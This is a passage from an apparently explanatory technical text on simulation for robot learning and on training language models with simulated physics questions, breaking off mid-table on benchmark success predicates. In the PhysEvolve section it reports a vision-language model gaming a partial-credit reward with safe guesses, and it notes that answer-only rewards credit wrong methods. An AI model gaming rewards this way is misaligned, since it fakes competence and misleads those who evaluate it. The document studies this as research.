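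Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, shortened training further by using fewer simulator steps. Their system XSoma trains a neural network to predict the robot's next state, then improves the policy on predicted rollouts about one second long. Because the network is differentiable, XSoma can calculate directly how changing each action would change the reward. On four H100 GPUs, it reached the target for walking accuracy in 0.77 minutes. On one H100, it took 2.5 minutes and an eighth as many simulator steps as FastSAC, which took about 9.5 minutes. These times exclude start-up and compilation, which add between 20 seconds and 3 minutes. The policies have run only in simulation, so these results don't show whether they transfer to real robots.

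Like Jakobi's Khepera controller, an earlier version of XSoma came to depend on noise. Every copy added random noise to the policy's actions to make it explore. After about 45 minutes of training, the policy sank into a crouch when it ran without noise, and fell in up to 61% of test rollouts. Removing the noise from half the copies solved the problem.

### Memory as identification

The gentle trial push mentioned earlier shows how a policy with memory can adapt to hidden friction. Suppose the robot may push the block twice, and the friction coefficient lies anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. A first push at 1.0 m/s moves the block between 0.09 and 0.26 m, well short of the target zone. If the block slides a distance d₁, in meters, the speed that takes it the rest of the way to the 1 m mark is

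$$v_2 = v_1\sqrt{\frac{1 - d_1}{d_1}}$$

On a floor with μ = 0.25, the first push moves the block 0.204 m, and the second should be at 1.98 m/s. The formula no longer contains the friction coefficient, so the policy only needs to learn how the first distance relates to the second speed. If the robot overestimates d₁ by 5%, the block stops about 5 cm short, still inside the zone. Two pushes can therefore succeed on every floor in the range, while the best single push succeeds on half of them.

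Aljalbout and colleagues use a mathematical framework in which the policy acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states that the agent updates after each action and observation. They note that in practice researchers often replace this distribution with a compact set of features. A network can compute these features from a window of recent observations or carry them forward from step to step.

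### Teacher-student training

Learning to identify the physics and learning the task at the same time is difficult. Teacher-student training separates the two by using *privileged information*, the simulator state that a real robot could not observe:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a teacher policy that receives the true friction, masses and other latent parameters along with its observations.
2. A student policy, which receives only the history of what the robot's sensors would measure, acts in new simulated rollouts.
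3. At every step, the program also computes what the teacher would have done.
4. The program adjusts the student to reduce the difference between the two actions.
5. Engineers put only the student on the robot.

The teacher's task is easier because nothing relevant is hidden from it. The student's task is easier too, since it gets a correct answer at every step instead of an occasional reward. The student has to act in step 2 because it makes mistakes the teacher would not, and it needs to learn to recover from them.

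However, a teacher that is given the friction never has to work it out. In the task with one push and μ between 0.2 and 0.6, the teacher succeeds on every floor by choosing the right speed for each. A student that can't see the friction minimizes its squared error by copying the teacher's average speed of 2.77 m/s. That speed succeeds on 41% of the floors, compared with 50% for the best single speed. Even if the rules allowed a second push, the student would not learn to make a gentle test push first, because the teacher never makes one. Further reinforcement learning on the student can correct this.

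### Rapid motor adaptation

Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a four-legged robot, has the student estimate the physics instead of copying actions. It works in two training phases:

1. An encoder network e compresses the latent parameters ξ into a short list of numbers, z = e(ξ). Reinforcement learning trains the encoder together with a policy that receives z and the current observation.
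2. The program then freezes both networks and trains an adaptation network g to estimate z from the recent history h of observations and actions, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\| g(h) - e(\xi) \right\|^2\right]$$

During the second phase, the policy acts on the estimate g(h), so the adaptation network learns from the motion that its own errors cause. On the real robot, the adaptation network keeps updating its estimate while the policy runs, and neither network needs further training.

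Estimating z can be easier than estimating every parameter. Different combinations of parameters can produce the same motion, as in the earlier example of a level and a sloping floor. If they also require the same action, the encoder can give them the same z.

The method works only if the robot's ordinary movements reveal the physics. Walking does this well because every footstep provides information about the ground. A robot that must choose its grip before touching an object has no earlier contact with that object to learn from.

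### Choosing which scenarios to train on

Uniform sampling wastes computation when many scenarios are too easy or impossible. Matthews and colleagues report that most random levels in Kinetix are one or the other. A curriculum instead selects scenarios that the current policy can learn from.

One measure for selecting them is *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a scenario and the policy's own:

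$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \xi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \xi) - J(\pi, \xi)$$

Another is the learnability p(1 − p) from the earlier discussion of Kinetix, where p is the policy's success rate. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the values are:

| Success rate p | Regret, if some policy always succeeds | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
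| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is highest for solvable levels that the policy always fails, and zero for impossible ones. But the best possible score is usually unknown, so algorithms have to estimate it, for example from the best score the policy has achieved so far. If the policy has never solved a level, that estimate can't distinguish whether the level is impossible or just hard.

Learnability can be calculated from the policy's success rate, p, alone. It peaks at p = 0.5 because the algorithm learns by comparing good outcomes with bad ones. Two attempts at the same level have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half at p = 0.5 and zero when the policy always or never succeeds. *Sampling for learnability* (SFL), the selection method Matthews and colleagues used, applies only where the physics is deterministic and each attempt either succeeds or fails. Some of the GPU simulators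 above would not strictly meet the requirement for deterministic physics.

A curriculum also changes which conditions the policy treats as normal. This does little harm in Kinetix, because its levels have no hidden parameters. But if floor friction were hidden, a curriculum that kept selecting floors near μ = 0.4 would teach the policy to make its first push as if 0.4 were typical, even if the designer's range were 0.2 to 0.6.

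### What the Kinetix agent learned

Matthews and colleagues trained agents on random small, medium or large levels, with five runs of 5 billion steps for each size. At the speeds they report, one run on a single GPU would take about 35 hours for small levels, 45 for medium and 70 for large. They then tested the agents on 74 hand-designed levels the agents had never trained on, including versions of pinball and standard walking tasks.

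- On small levels, the agent solved most of the test levels.
- On medium levels, it solved fewer, but still succeeded on a number of them.
- On large levels, it improved slowly and unevenly, perhaps because unsolvable levels left it less useful training data.

Selecting levels by learnability beat uniform sampling at every level size. On large levels, an agent trained with uniform sampling did worse on the test levels than one that acted at random.

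Two other curriculum methods, *prioritized level replay* and ACCEL, did not significantly beat uniform sampling on medium or large levels. Prioritized level replay stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them, while ACCEL also makes small edits to the stored levels. Both had worked in simpler environments, mostly grid worlds. These results suggest that a curriculum's success there may not carry over to more varied physics, though Matthews and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

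To test whether the agent had learned to move purposefully, the researchers placed a goal out of reach at the top of the screen and measured whether the agent moved its body underneath it. The agent did so reliably with a car and a thruster-driven body, and somewhat less reliably with a snake. With 2,000 random bodies, the tendency was weak but measurable.

#### Fine-tuning

General training also helped the agent learn hard levels. Matthews and colleagues took an agent trained on medium levels and fine-tuned it on each large test level separately. On average, it learned faster than an agent starting from scratch. Fine-tuning was far better on three of the four levels they examined closely and slower on the other.

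The clearest example is a level where a car must back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Moving away reduces its reward, so an agent trained from scratch never reached the goal in 1 billion steps. The general agent, trained on large levels, succeeded about 5% of the time without having seen the level. That is roughly 100 successes to learn from in 2,048 parallel attempts, and after a little fine-tuning the agent succeeded reliably. However, the general agent had already trained for 5 billion steps, so the comparison favors it unless the designer can reuse that training for many tasks. Only 2 of the 74 test levels were solved by fine-tuning but not by training from scratch.

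### When diversity gets in the way

The main Kinetix experiments switched the agent to different training tasks at most once, when fine-tuning began. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents on ten sets of tasks in sequence. The tasks were set in Banyan, a grid world where an agent must combine objects in the right order. The more varied the tasks in each set, the less the agent's success rate dropped when the next set began.

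Over the full sequence, though, too much variety held the agents back. With 256 combinations of map and task structure per set, success at the end of a set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 65,536 combinations, it was 79% on the third and only 81% on the tenth. Meanwhile, success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% without further training on it.

The number of combinations alone can't explain that contrast, because the first and tenth sets were equally large. Seth and colleagues suggest that early tasks shape what the network represents, so it later refines the skills all the sets share but doesn't learn the details of each new set. Larger networks, a different memory design and three methods intended for continual learning did not remove the plateau. Repeating the experiment in Kinetix produced the same pattern at lower success rates. Most of these experiments used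 only three random seeds, and none involved a real robot.

The finding is consistent with the benefit of fine-tuning in Kinetix, where the agent switched once, to a single level. It matters more for a team that keeps revising its generator while training the same policy. Retraining from scratch avoids the problem, and takes minutes for a walking robot but days for an agent like the one in Kinetix.

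### From generated scenes to a real arm

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Robot VLAs with Generative 3D Worlds*, tested on hardware whether training in generated scenes helps. They started with π₀, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural policy that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. They first trained it to imitate recorded demonstrations, then improved it with a version of PPO in 100 generated tabletop scenes. The task was to pick up a named object and place it on another, and the policy was rewarded only for success. Training took five days on eight GPUs, far longer than for the walking policies, which use small networks and no camera.

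In simulation, they varied the number of training scenes and tested each policy on 50 scenes it had not seen:

| Training scenes | Success on training scenes | Success on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% |

Success on new scenes rose quickly at first and had nearly leveled off by 25 scenes. Success on training scenes declined, probably because each update used a fixed amount of data, which left less practice for each scene. A policy trained on three hand-designed scenes succeeded 96.7% of the time on them but only 36.0% on the generated ones.

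On the real arm, they compared the imitation policy with the one fine-tuned in all 100 generated scenes, running each policy 10 times in each of 12 physical scenes. Success rose from 26 of 120 trials (21.7%) to 90 of 120 (75%). Most of the improvement came from fewer execution errors, such as poor grasps and drops, which fell from 66.7% of trials to 18.3%. With a screwdriver, which was absent from the generated scenes, success rose from 0 to 5 of 10 trials.

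The difference is far too large to be chance, but the hardware trials don't measure how much of it came from the variety of scenes. That would require testing the same arm with a policy fine-tuned in one or three scenes. The evidence for the effect of variety comes only from simulation, and all of it concerns picking up and placing objects.

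## Training and testing language models on simulated physics

Robot policies learn from simulated scenarios by acting in them, but a language model can learn from the same scenarios by answering written questions, because the simulator has already computed the answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues built Sim2Reason, the mechanics generator described earlier, for this purpose. Physics has far fewer published questions with known answers than mathematics, and a simulator can generate as many as a training run needs.

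### From a recorded motion to a checkable answer

In the earlier pulley example, blocks of 3 kg and 2 kg hang from a string, and the heavier one accelerates downward at 1.96 m/s². If it starts from rest, it moves at 3.92 m/s after 2 s. Sim2Reason can turn that one recording into three types of question:

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | How fast is the 3 kg block moving after 2 s? | 3.92 m/s |
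| Reverse | The lighter block is 2 kg, and the heavier one moves at 3.92 m/s after 2 s. What is the heavier one's mass? | 3 kg |
| Symbolic | How fast is the block of mass m₁ moving after time t? | (m₁ − m₂)gt/(m₁ + m₂) |

A final answer receives a reward of 1 if it falls within the 5% tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The tolerance is there because the simulator's own values are approximate. For the numeric question, any answer from 3.72 to 4.12 m/s is accepted. A model that rounds g to 10 m/s² gets 4.00 m/s and receives the reward. One that leaves out the force needed to accelerate the lighter block gets 6.53 m/s and receives nothing. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a wrong method that lands within 5% receives as much as a correct one.

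The model writes several answers to each question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, r̄ is the mean reward in the group and σᵣ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The program uses these advantages to update the model, limiting each change as PPO does. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the program draws another question. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p) for a success rate p, the same quantity that Kinetix uses to select levels.

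### What the Olympiad scores show

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, for 200 rounds of 32 numeric questions, or about 6,400 questions per model. The newer Qwen3-30B writes much longer answers, so they trained it for only 100 rounds. They then tested the models on new simulated questions and on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

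| Model | Simulated, before | Simulated, after | Olympiad, before | Olympiad, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8% | 12.5% | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 16.3% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9% | 21.9% | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8% | 17.4% | 35.6% | 40.0% |

The paper's abstract reports an Olympiad gain of 5 to 10 percentage points, but its table shows 4.3 to 7.5, or about three to six more correct answers on 77 problems. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of problems, so they are probably averages over several attempts at each one. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on individual answers, but not on which problems the set contains. All five models improved, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

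The 32B model also improved on other written exams. Its largest gain was 17.9 points, from 34.4% to 52.3%, on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. It gained 3.7 and 3.1 points on two other physics benchmarks. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that many JEEBench questions closely match the phenomena in their simulator, so the largest gain came on the test most similar to the training.

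### Which training choices mattered

The choice of training questions seemed to matter a great deal for the 3B model. Training on unfiltered questions raised its Olympiad score from 5.7% to only 7.1%, while removing questions with shortcuts, using the ablation test described earlier, raised it to 13.2%. Symbolic questions raised the score to 7.5%, and reverse questions hardly changed it. These differences amount to a few problems in one small model, so the ranking of question types may not hold for larger models.

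The training method also made a difference. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written solutions instead of finding its own. Prabhudesai and colleagues fine-tuned the 32B model on 200,000 solutions from stronger OpenAI models. Its score on simulated questions rose by 2 points, but its Olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%. They suggest that imitation moved the model too far from its original state and erased some of its general skills. The imitation data contained about 30 times as many questions as the reinforcement learning run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

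### Physics or general reasoning?

The 32B model also got better at mathematics after training only on simulated mechanics. It gained 4.4 points on MATH 500, a set of competition-style problems, and 1.7 points on a harder contest, so some of what it learned was not specific to physics.

When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the 3B model on DAPO-17K, a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, its physics Olympiad score rose from 5.7% to 10.0%. Training on simulated mechanics instead raised it to 13.2%. Mathematics alone therefore produced a gain of 4.3 points, more than half of the 7.5-point gain from simulated mechanics. The simulated set in this comparison had only about 1,000 questions, so simulated physics may still be the more efficient training material for a small model.

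The 32B model trained on simulated physics does not show this advantage. It scores 25.2% on the Olympiad problems, while two published models trained on mathematics from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, score 24.7% and 25.5%. The paper reports that Sim2Reason outperforms both, but it bases this comparison on a different model, Qwen3-30B, which scored 35.6% before training on simulated physics and 40.0% after.

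The sample solutions show improvements in both physics and arithmetic. In one problem, a satellite's engine thrusts straight toward Earth, at a right angle to its orbital motion. The untrained model subtracted the two speeds, while the trained model correctly combined them as the sides of a right triangle. In another problem, about a comet's orbit, the untrained model chose the right law but lost a factor of ten in the arithmetic. Qwen3-30B's accuracy also rose along with the length of its answers, which is consistent with the model having learned to write out more of its working. Training on simulated mechanics probably teaches small models some physics, but the evidence doesn't show that better physics accounts for the whole gain.

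### A second meaning of "sim-to-real"

Prabhudesai and colleagues call their result sim-to-real transfer, but their "real" test consists of exam problems written by people. They did not compare the models' answers with measured motion. Olympiad problems idealize the world much as the simulator does, with weightless strings and frictionless pulleys, and their official answers come from the same laws of mechanics. A model could therefore score 100% without being able to predict the effects of gear backlash or battery sag.

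The test instead changed the language and the type of problem. The training questions combine template phrases, while exam authors write freely and often rely on diagrams, which GPT-4o converted to text captions for this test. Some problems also involve scenes that the generator can't build, such as a rocket leaving a planet while a star also pulls on it. The 32B model failed all eight attempts at that problem before training and succeeded in four of eight afterward, which is evidence of generalization but not evidence about the reality gap.

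Simulated questions could also serve as a test. Across the models and training runs in the paper, the rank correlation between simulated and Olympiad scores is 0.79. This measure, Spearman's ρ, compares only the order of the n models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. For the five untrained models in the table, only the 7B and 14B models change places, so ρ is 0.90. Such a high value is not surprising in a group that ranges from very weak to fairly strong models, since almost any hard test would put them in a similar order.

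Training on the simulated questions weakens the relationship between simulated and Olympiad scores. The trained Qwen2.5-32B beats the untrained Qwen3-30B on simulated questions, 21.9% to 14.8%, but loses to it on the Olympiad, 25.2% to 35.6%. Simulated questions are therefore a reasonable way to compare models that haven't trained on them, but not to compare those models with ones that have.

### Learning from simulated video

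Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysEvolve*, extended the approach to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. They used Qwen3-VL-8B both to write the scenarios and to answer questions about them. In each round of training:

1. The model writes a short program that sets up a scene, such as balls, walls and platforms with pits between them.
2. A physics engine runs the scene, then runs copies of it with certain objects removed.
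3. The program turns the results into multiple-choice questions, such as which pit a ball would land in without a particular wall.
4. The model watches a video of the original run only, and earns a reward for choosing the correct option.

The copies provide answers that no ordinary video could, because a recording contains only what actually happened.

An earlier design failed because it gave partial credit for answers close to the simulated value. The model learned to make safe guesses, such as that an object started at rest or that a parameter had the middle value of its range. When predicting what would happen next, it received an average reward of 0.37 without giving a single exactly correct answer in 100 rounds. In a task about physical parameters, its average reward was 0.79, though only 5.4% of its answers were exactly right. Sim2Reason's 5% rule avoids this problem by giving no credit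 for answers outside the limit.

#### Transfer to cloth, fluids and real video

The training scenes contained only rigid bodies. The abstract of *PhysEvolve* reports transfer to cloth, fluids, soft bodies and real video, but the detailed results are mixed:

| Test | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 450 | 48.0% | 47.1% |
| Fluid | 450 | 24.9% | 28.4% |
| Rope | 600 | 30.8% | 32.2% |
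| Soft bodies | 450 | 46.7% | 52.9% |
| Real video | 3,057 | 53.9% | 54.5% |

The first four rows come from ContPhy, a benchmark of simulated scenes. The overall gain there was 48 correct answers out of 1,950 questions, and two types of question account for 31 of those 48. One type asks where a ball would go if a wall disappeared. The other, called Goal-Pit, asks which wall to remove so that a ball lands in a given pit. The score on the 90 Goal-Pit questions rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, the paper's largest gain, but the training templates use nearly the same wording and the same kinds of answer options.

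Hu and colleagues also trained a version without the copies and the questions that depend on them, and it scored only 21.1% on Goal-Pit. The gain therefore came from that part of the training. But this comparison doesn't show whether the model learned to reason about removing objects or just learned the question format, since that training provided both. Goal-Pit questions with different wording would be a better test.

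The evidence for transfer to real video is weak. The overall gain was 0.6 points, or 17 questions, and the version with the flawed partial-credit reward gained 1.9 points. Hu and colleagues ran each version only once, so differences this small could come from random variation between training runs. The gain on simulated questions about thrown objects is more convincing. Out of 410 questions, the trained model corrected 69 of the original model's mistakes and made 33 new ones.

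### Models that act in physics puzzles

In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models can control motion, not just answer questions about it, by having them play six physics games, including PHYRE, Kinetix, pool, Angry Birds and Cut the Rope. To keep the focus on physics, they labeled the movable parts in most of the games and replaced fine control with a limited set of actions. In PHYRE, for example, a model chooses one of five sizes for a ball and one of 25 grid cells to place it in. The ball must then set off a chain of events that brings two objects together.

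Even so, the best models of mid-2025 generally solved fewer than 4% of PHYRE puzzles on the first attempt, and the best result after ten attempts was 23.1%. They did better at I-PHYRE, a game of removing blocks at the right moments, where OpenAI's o3 solved 81.7% within ten attempts.

A high score didn't always indicate an understanding of physics. GPT-4o-mini won every game of pool, while a player choosing random actions won 48%. No model planned where the cue ball would stop or made real use of spin. The models hit the target ball as hard as possible on the most direct line to a pocket. The simulator had no randomness, so a shot that worked once worked every time.

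Models also described motion better than they could produce it. In one Kinetix level, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly described how a robot arm should swing toward its target, then chose motor commands that didn't achieve it. Four attempts later, it gave a similar description and the same commands. Asking models to predict the result before acting improved performance a little on some simple tasks and often worsened it on harder ones.

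#### Training on two games and testing on four

Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPRL*, tested whether practice in some physics games carries over to others. They trained small Qwen2.5 vision-language models by reinforcement learning on PHYRE and I-PHYRE. The models' input included their earlier failed attempts at a puzzle, so they could learn to change their approach. The researchers also trained a second network to predict whether an action would succeed, and used its predictions to help choose among the options. They then tested the two networks together on the other four games without further training. The table combines results from both papers.

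| Game | Random actions | 7B model, untrained | 7B model, trained | Best general model | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 17.6% | 20.6% | 47.1% | 41.2% | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4% | 9.1% | 21.2% | 26.1% | 41.4% |
| Pool, 15 attempts | 48.0% | 26.5% | 71.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Kinetix | 21.4% | 13.5% | 19.0% | 26.9% | not reported |

The Angry Birds result is the best evidence of transfer, though the gain was only from 7 to 16 levels solved out of 34. At pool, the trained model never won on its first attempt, so its improvement came from retrying. On Kinetix, it still did worse than random play. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Kinetix requiring fine control of individual parts, whereas the other games mostly depend on how whole objects move.

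Most of the improvement came from training the model that chooses actions. The second network added about 1.5 points on Angry Birds and at most about 4 on any of the four games. The choice of training game also mattered. Without the second network, a model trained only on PHYRE solved 41.2% of Angry Birds levels, while one trained only on I-PHYRE solved 23.5%.

A model can also fail a puzzle for reasons other than poor physical reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability in point and click puzzle games?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash understood the scenes and made good plans but clicked in the wrong places. Two other models clicked accurately but couldn't plan several steps ahead. The labels in *DeepPHY* reduce the problem of inaccurate actions but don't remove it, because a model playing Angry Birds still has to choose an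 angle and a power from a picture.

### How current frontier models do

The strongest systems now do well on written physics exams. Huawei's assistant Xiaoyi scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory exam of the 2026 Physics Olympiad, above the gold-medal threshold, according to an article promoting the assistant on the Chinese news site Qianlong (千龙网, 2026). That exam covered more than mechanics and used different marking, so the score isn't directly comparable with the 40.0% of the best Sim2Reason model. But the models in the Sim2Reason study were clearly much weaker than the best current systems, and their gains from simulated questions don't show that a system already scoring near the maximum would benefit.

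Longer physics tasks are still hard. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) gives agents 56 research tasks in nine areas of physics. The best agent tested, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 runs (27%). Experts who reviewed the runs blamed the failures on a lack of rigor more than on gaps in knowledge. For example, an agent would check a result with reasoning that assumed it.

Models also remain much better at household planning than at bodily control. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 achieved 16 of 20 household goals, such as heating an object or putting it away, in the simulated environment ALFWorld. It completed only two of 13 navigation and sitting tasks. Opus 5.5 completed three of the navigation tasks and none of the eight sitting tasks. These results resemble the gap between description and control in *DeepPHY*, but the tasks are too different to show whether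 that gap has narrowed since 2025. Running current models on *DeepPHY*'s six games would show this directly.

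## Testing agents on scenarios they have not seen

A high test score shows that an agent can handle scenarios like those in the test. How far the result generalizes beyond them depends on how they differ from the training scenarios. The easiest test uses new seeds to generate scenarios with the same rules and parameter ranges as in training. A harder test sets a parameter outside its training range, and the hardest changes the scenario's structure or goal.

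### New seeds, new values and new structures

Suppose two policies were trained on tables with a friction coefficient μ between 0.3 and 0.4, always with the mark 1 m away. One pushes the block once, at 2.6 m/s. The other first pushes it at 1.0 m/s, then uses the distance it slid to calculate the speed of a second push.

| Test | Scenario | One push | Two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | μ = 0.37 | 0.93 m, success | 1.00 m, success |
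| New value | μ = 0.25 | 1.38 m, miss | 1.00 m, success |
| New structure | μ = 0.35, rising to 0.70 after the first 0.5 m | 0.74 m, miss | 0.75 m, miss |
| New goal | μ = 0.35, mark 2 m away | 0.99 m, miss | 1.00 m, miss |

Success on new seeds shows that a policy works across the generator's range and hasn't just memorized particular tables. Distinguishing these two policies takes a test like the one at μ = 0.25, because only the second policy has a rule that holds outside the range. A single test just outside the range would be weak evidence, though, since the one-push policy succeeds for any μ from 0.29 to 0.43.

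Both policies fail the last two tests. The two-push rule assumes that friction is the same along the whole path, and neither policy needed the mark's position during training. Such failures may mean only that training gave the policies no chance to learn what the tests require. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, reduces this ambiguity in eight of its tasks by pairing new task specifications with skills that appear in the training data in other contexts.

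### PHYRE's two splits

PHYRE (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019), the ball-placing game mentioned earlier, was built to separate two of these levels. It has 25 puzzle templates with 100 puzzles each. Puzzles in a template share a goal but differ in details such as where the objects start. *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning* (2022) describes the *within-template* split as training an agent on 80% of the puzzles in every template and testing it on the rest. In the *cross-template* split, the agent trains on 20 templates and is tested on the other five.

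| Agent | Solved in 10 attempts, within-template | Solved in 10 attempts, cross-template |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Trained network | 81.4% | 34.5% |
| Trained network that keeps learning during the test | no gain | 58.2% |

The trained network lost more than half of its score on new templates but still did about five times better than chance, so part of what it learned carried over. Its within-template score also reflects more than recall of fixed answers. *Forward Prediction for Physical Reasoning* (2020) points out that a small change in the ball's placement can turn a failure into a solution.

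The 58.2% is harder to interpret because that network learned from up to 100 attempts at each test puzzle, even when its score counted only the first ten. Many of those puzzles shared a template, so templates that were new to the network at the start of the test became familiar during it.

*Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021) criticizes PHYRE for not guaranteeing that the training templates contain the physical rules that the test templates require. A low cross-template score can therefore reflect rules missing from the training set. Newer methods still did worse across templates than within them. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reports that they needed very few attempts within templates but often ten or more across them.

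### What new seeds cannot rule out

An agent can't pass a test of freshly generated scenarios by memorizing answers, because it will almost never see the same scenario twice. But it can still learn patterns specific to the generator. Suppose a bug makes the generator draw the table's color and its friction from the same random number, so that darker tables are always rougher. A camera-based policy could then infer the friction from the color. It would pass tests on any number of new seeds but fail on a real table, where color doesn't predict friction.

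A tester can look for such habits by drawing the quantities independently in the test, or by having someone else write the test generator. A *sim-to-sim test* is another check, in which a policy trained in one physics engine runs in a different one. *SimEX* (2026) applies the idea to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. In two of its three task families, the agent practices in MuJoCo and is tested in Isaac Sim, where the contact solver, object models and physical parameters differ. The agent can't inspect the second simulator's state or code. This test catches habits that depend on one engine, but not habits that depend on simplifications both engines share.

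### Random tests and frozen scenes

Some benchmarks use a fixed list of saved scenes, which lets people check in advance that each scene is solvable and gives every agent the same difficulties. But developers adjust their agents after seeing the scores, and published solutions can end up in a language model's training data. New random scenes avoid both problems.

A good compromise is to draw a new batch of scenarios for each comparison and test every agent on it. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses this method for its final decision, running each candidate policy and a reference policy on the same new scenarios. Bakhtin and colleagues instead chose ten fixed splits and asked researchers to tune their agents only on a separate validation set.

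### How many rollouts a test needs

A success rate measured on a limited number of rollouts is uncertain. For k successes in n independent rollouts, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the ends of the 95% Wilson interval are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 80 successes in 100 rollouts, this interval is about 71% to 87%. For 8 in 10, it is 49% to 94%, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists for tests of that size. Even 800 in 1,000 leaves a range of 77% to 82%. The interval covers only random variation in sampling from one generator, so it doesn't measure performance on tables that the generator can't produce.

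Comparing two agents takes more rollouts. According to *Physical AI*, each agent needs about 356 independent trials for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the 5% significance level.

#### Paired seeds

Running both agents on the same seeds usually reduces this number, because hard scenarios then count against both. The standard method, McNemar's test, ignores the scenarios where both agents succeed or both fail. If only agent A succeeds in b scenarios and only agent B in c, the exact two-sided p-value for b ≠ c is

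$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

This is the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as b to c. In both rows below, agent A succeeds in 80 of 100 scenarios and agent B in 70.

| Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 12 | 2 | 18 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |

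The first row is fairly strong evidence that A is better, and the second row is weak evidence. If each agent had been tested on different scenarios, the same two scores would give a p-value of about 0.10. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs can detect a difference of 20 percentage points, though the number of pairs needed depends on how often the two policies disagree.

Conditions are much easier to match in simulation than on hardware. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a real robot policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, then in 0 of 8 with identical starting conditions after an unrelated change to the lab. In simulation, the main obstacle is an engine that produces different motion across runs with the same seed, as some GPU engines do.

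#### Dependent rollouts and early stopping

All these calculations assume independent rollouts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, warns that each job in a run depends on what earlier jobs left behind, so counting jobs as separate trials underestimates the uncertainty. The same problem arises when testing on new structures. PHYRE's cross-template test has 500 puzzles but only five templates, and the trained network's score had a standard deviation of 10.2 points across splits, compared with 1.9 within templates. For a claim about new templates or objects, adding templates or objects helps far more than adding rollouts.

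Stopping as soon as one agent appears ahead also invalidates an ordinary test, because chance alone will often put one ahead at some point. Sequential tests account for this. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one that needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. The sequential test also distinguished policies sooner with scores for partial progress than with only success or failure.

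### Why averages hide rare failures

In the first block example, the push succeeded in five sixths of the scenarios but failed on every table with μ below 0.33. Its success rate on those tables was therefore 0%, although its overall rate was 83%. Because a simulator records every latent parameter, a tester can sort the failures by friction, mass or delay to find ranges like this one.

Rare failures often don't appear in small tests. A policy that fails once in 1,000 rollouts on average has a 90% chance of completing 100 rollouts without a failure. It takes about 3,000 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and simulation makes it practical to run that many.

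### When the success predicate is wrong

More rollouts don't help if the success predicate is wrong. Many benchmarks end a rollout as soon as the predicate is satisfied. If the block's predicate checked only its position, a push at 2.8 m/s on a table with μ = 0.3 would count as a success. The block would enter the zone at 1.8 m/s, and the rollout would end before the block could slide out the other side.

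Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the predicates of three robot benchmarks. They call it a *phantom success* when a predicate accepts a rollout that doesn't fulfill the instruction, and a *silent failure* when it rejects one that does. They found five causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
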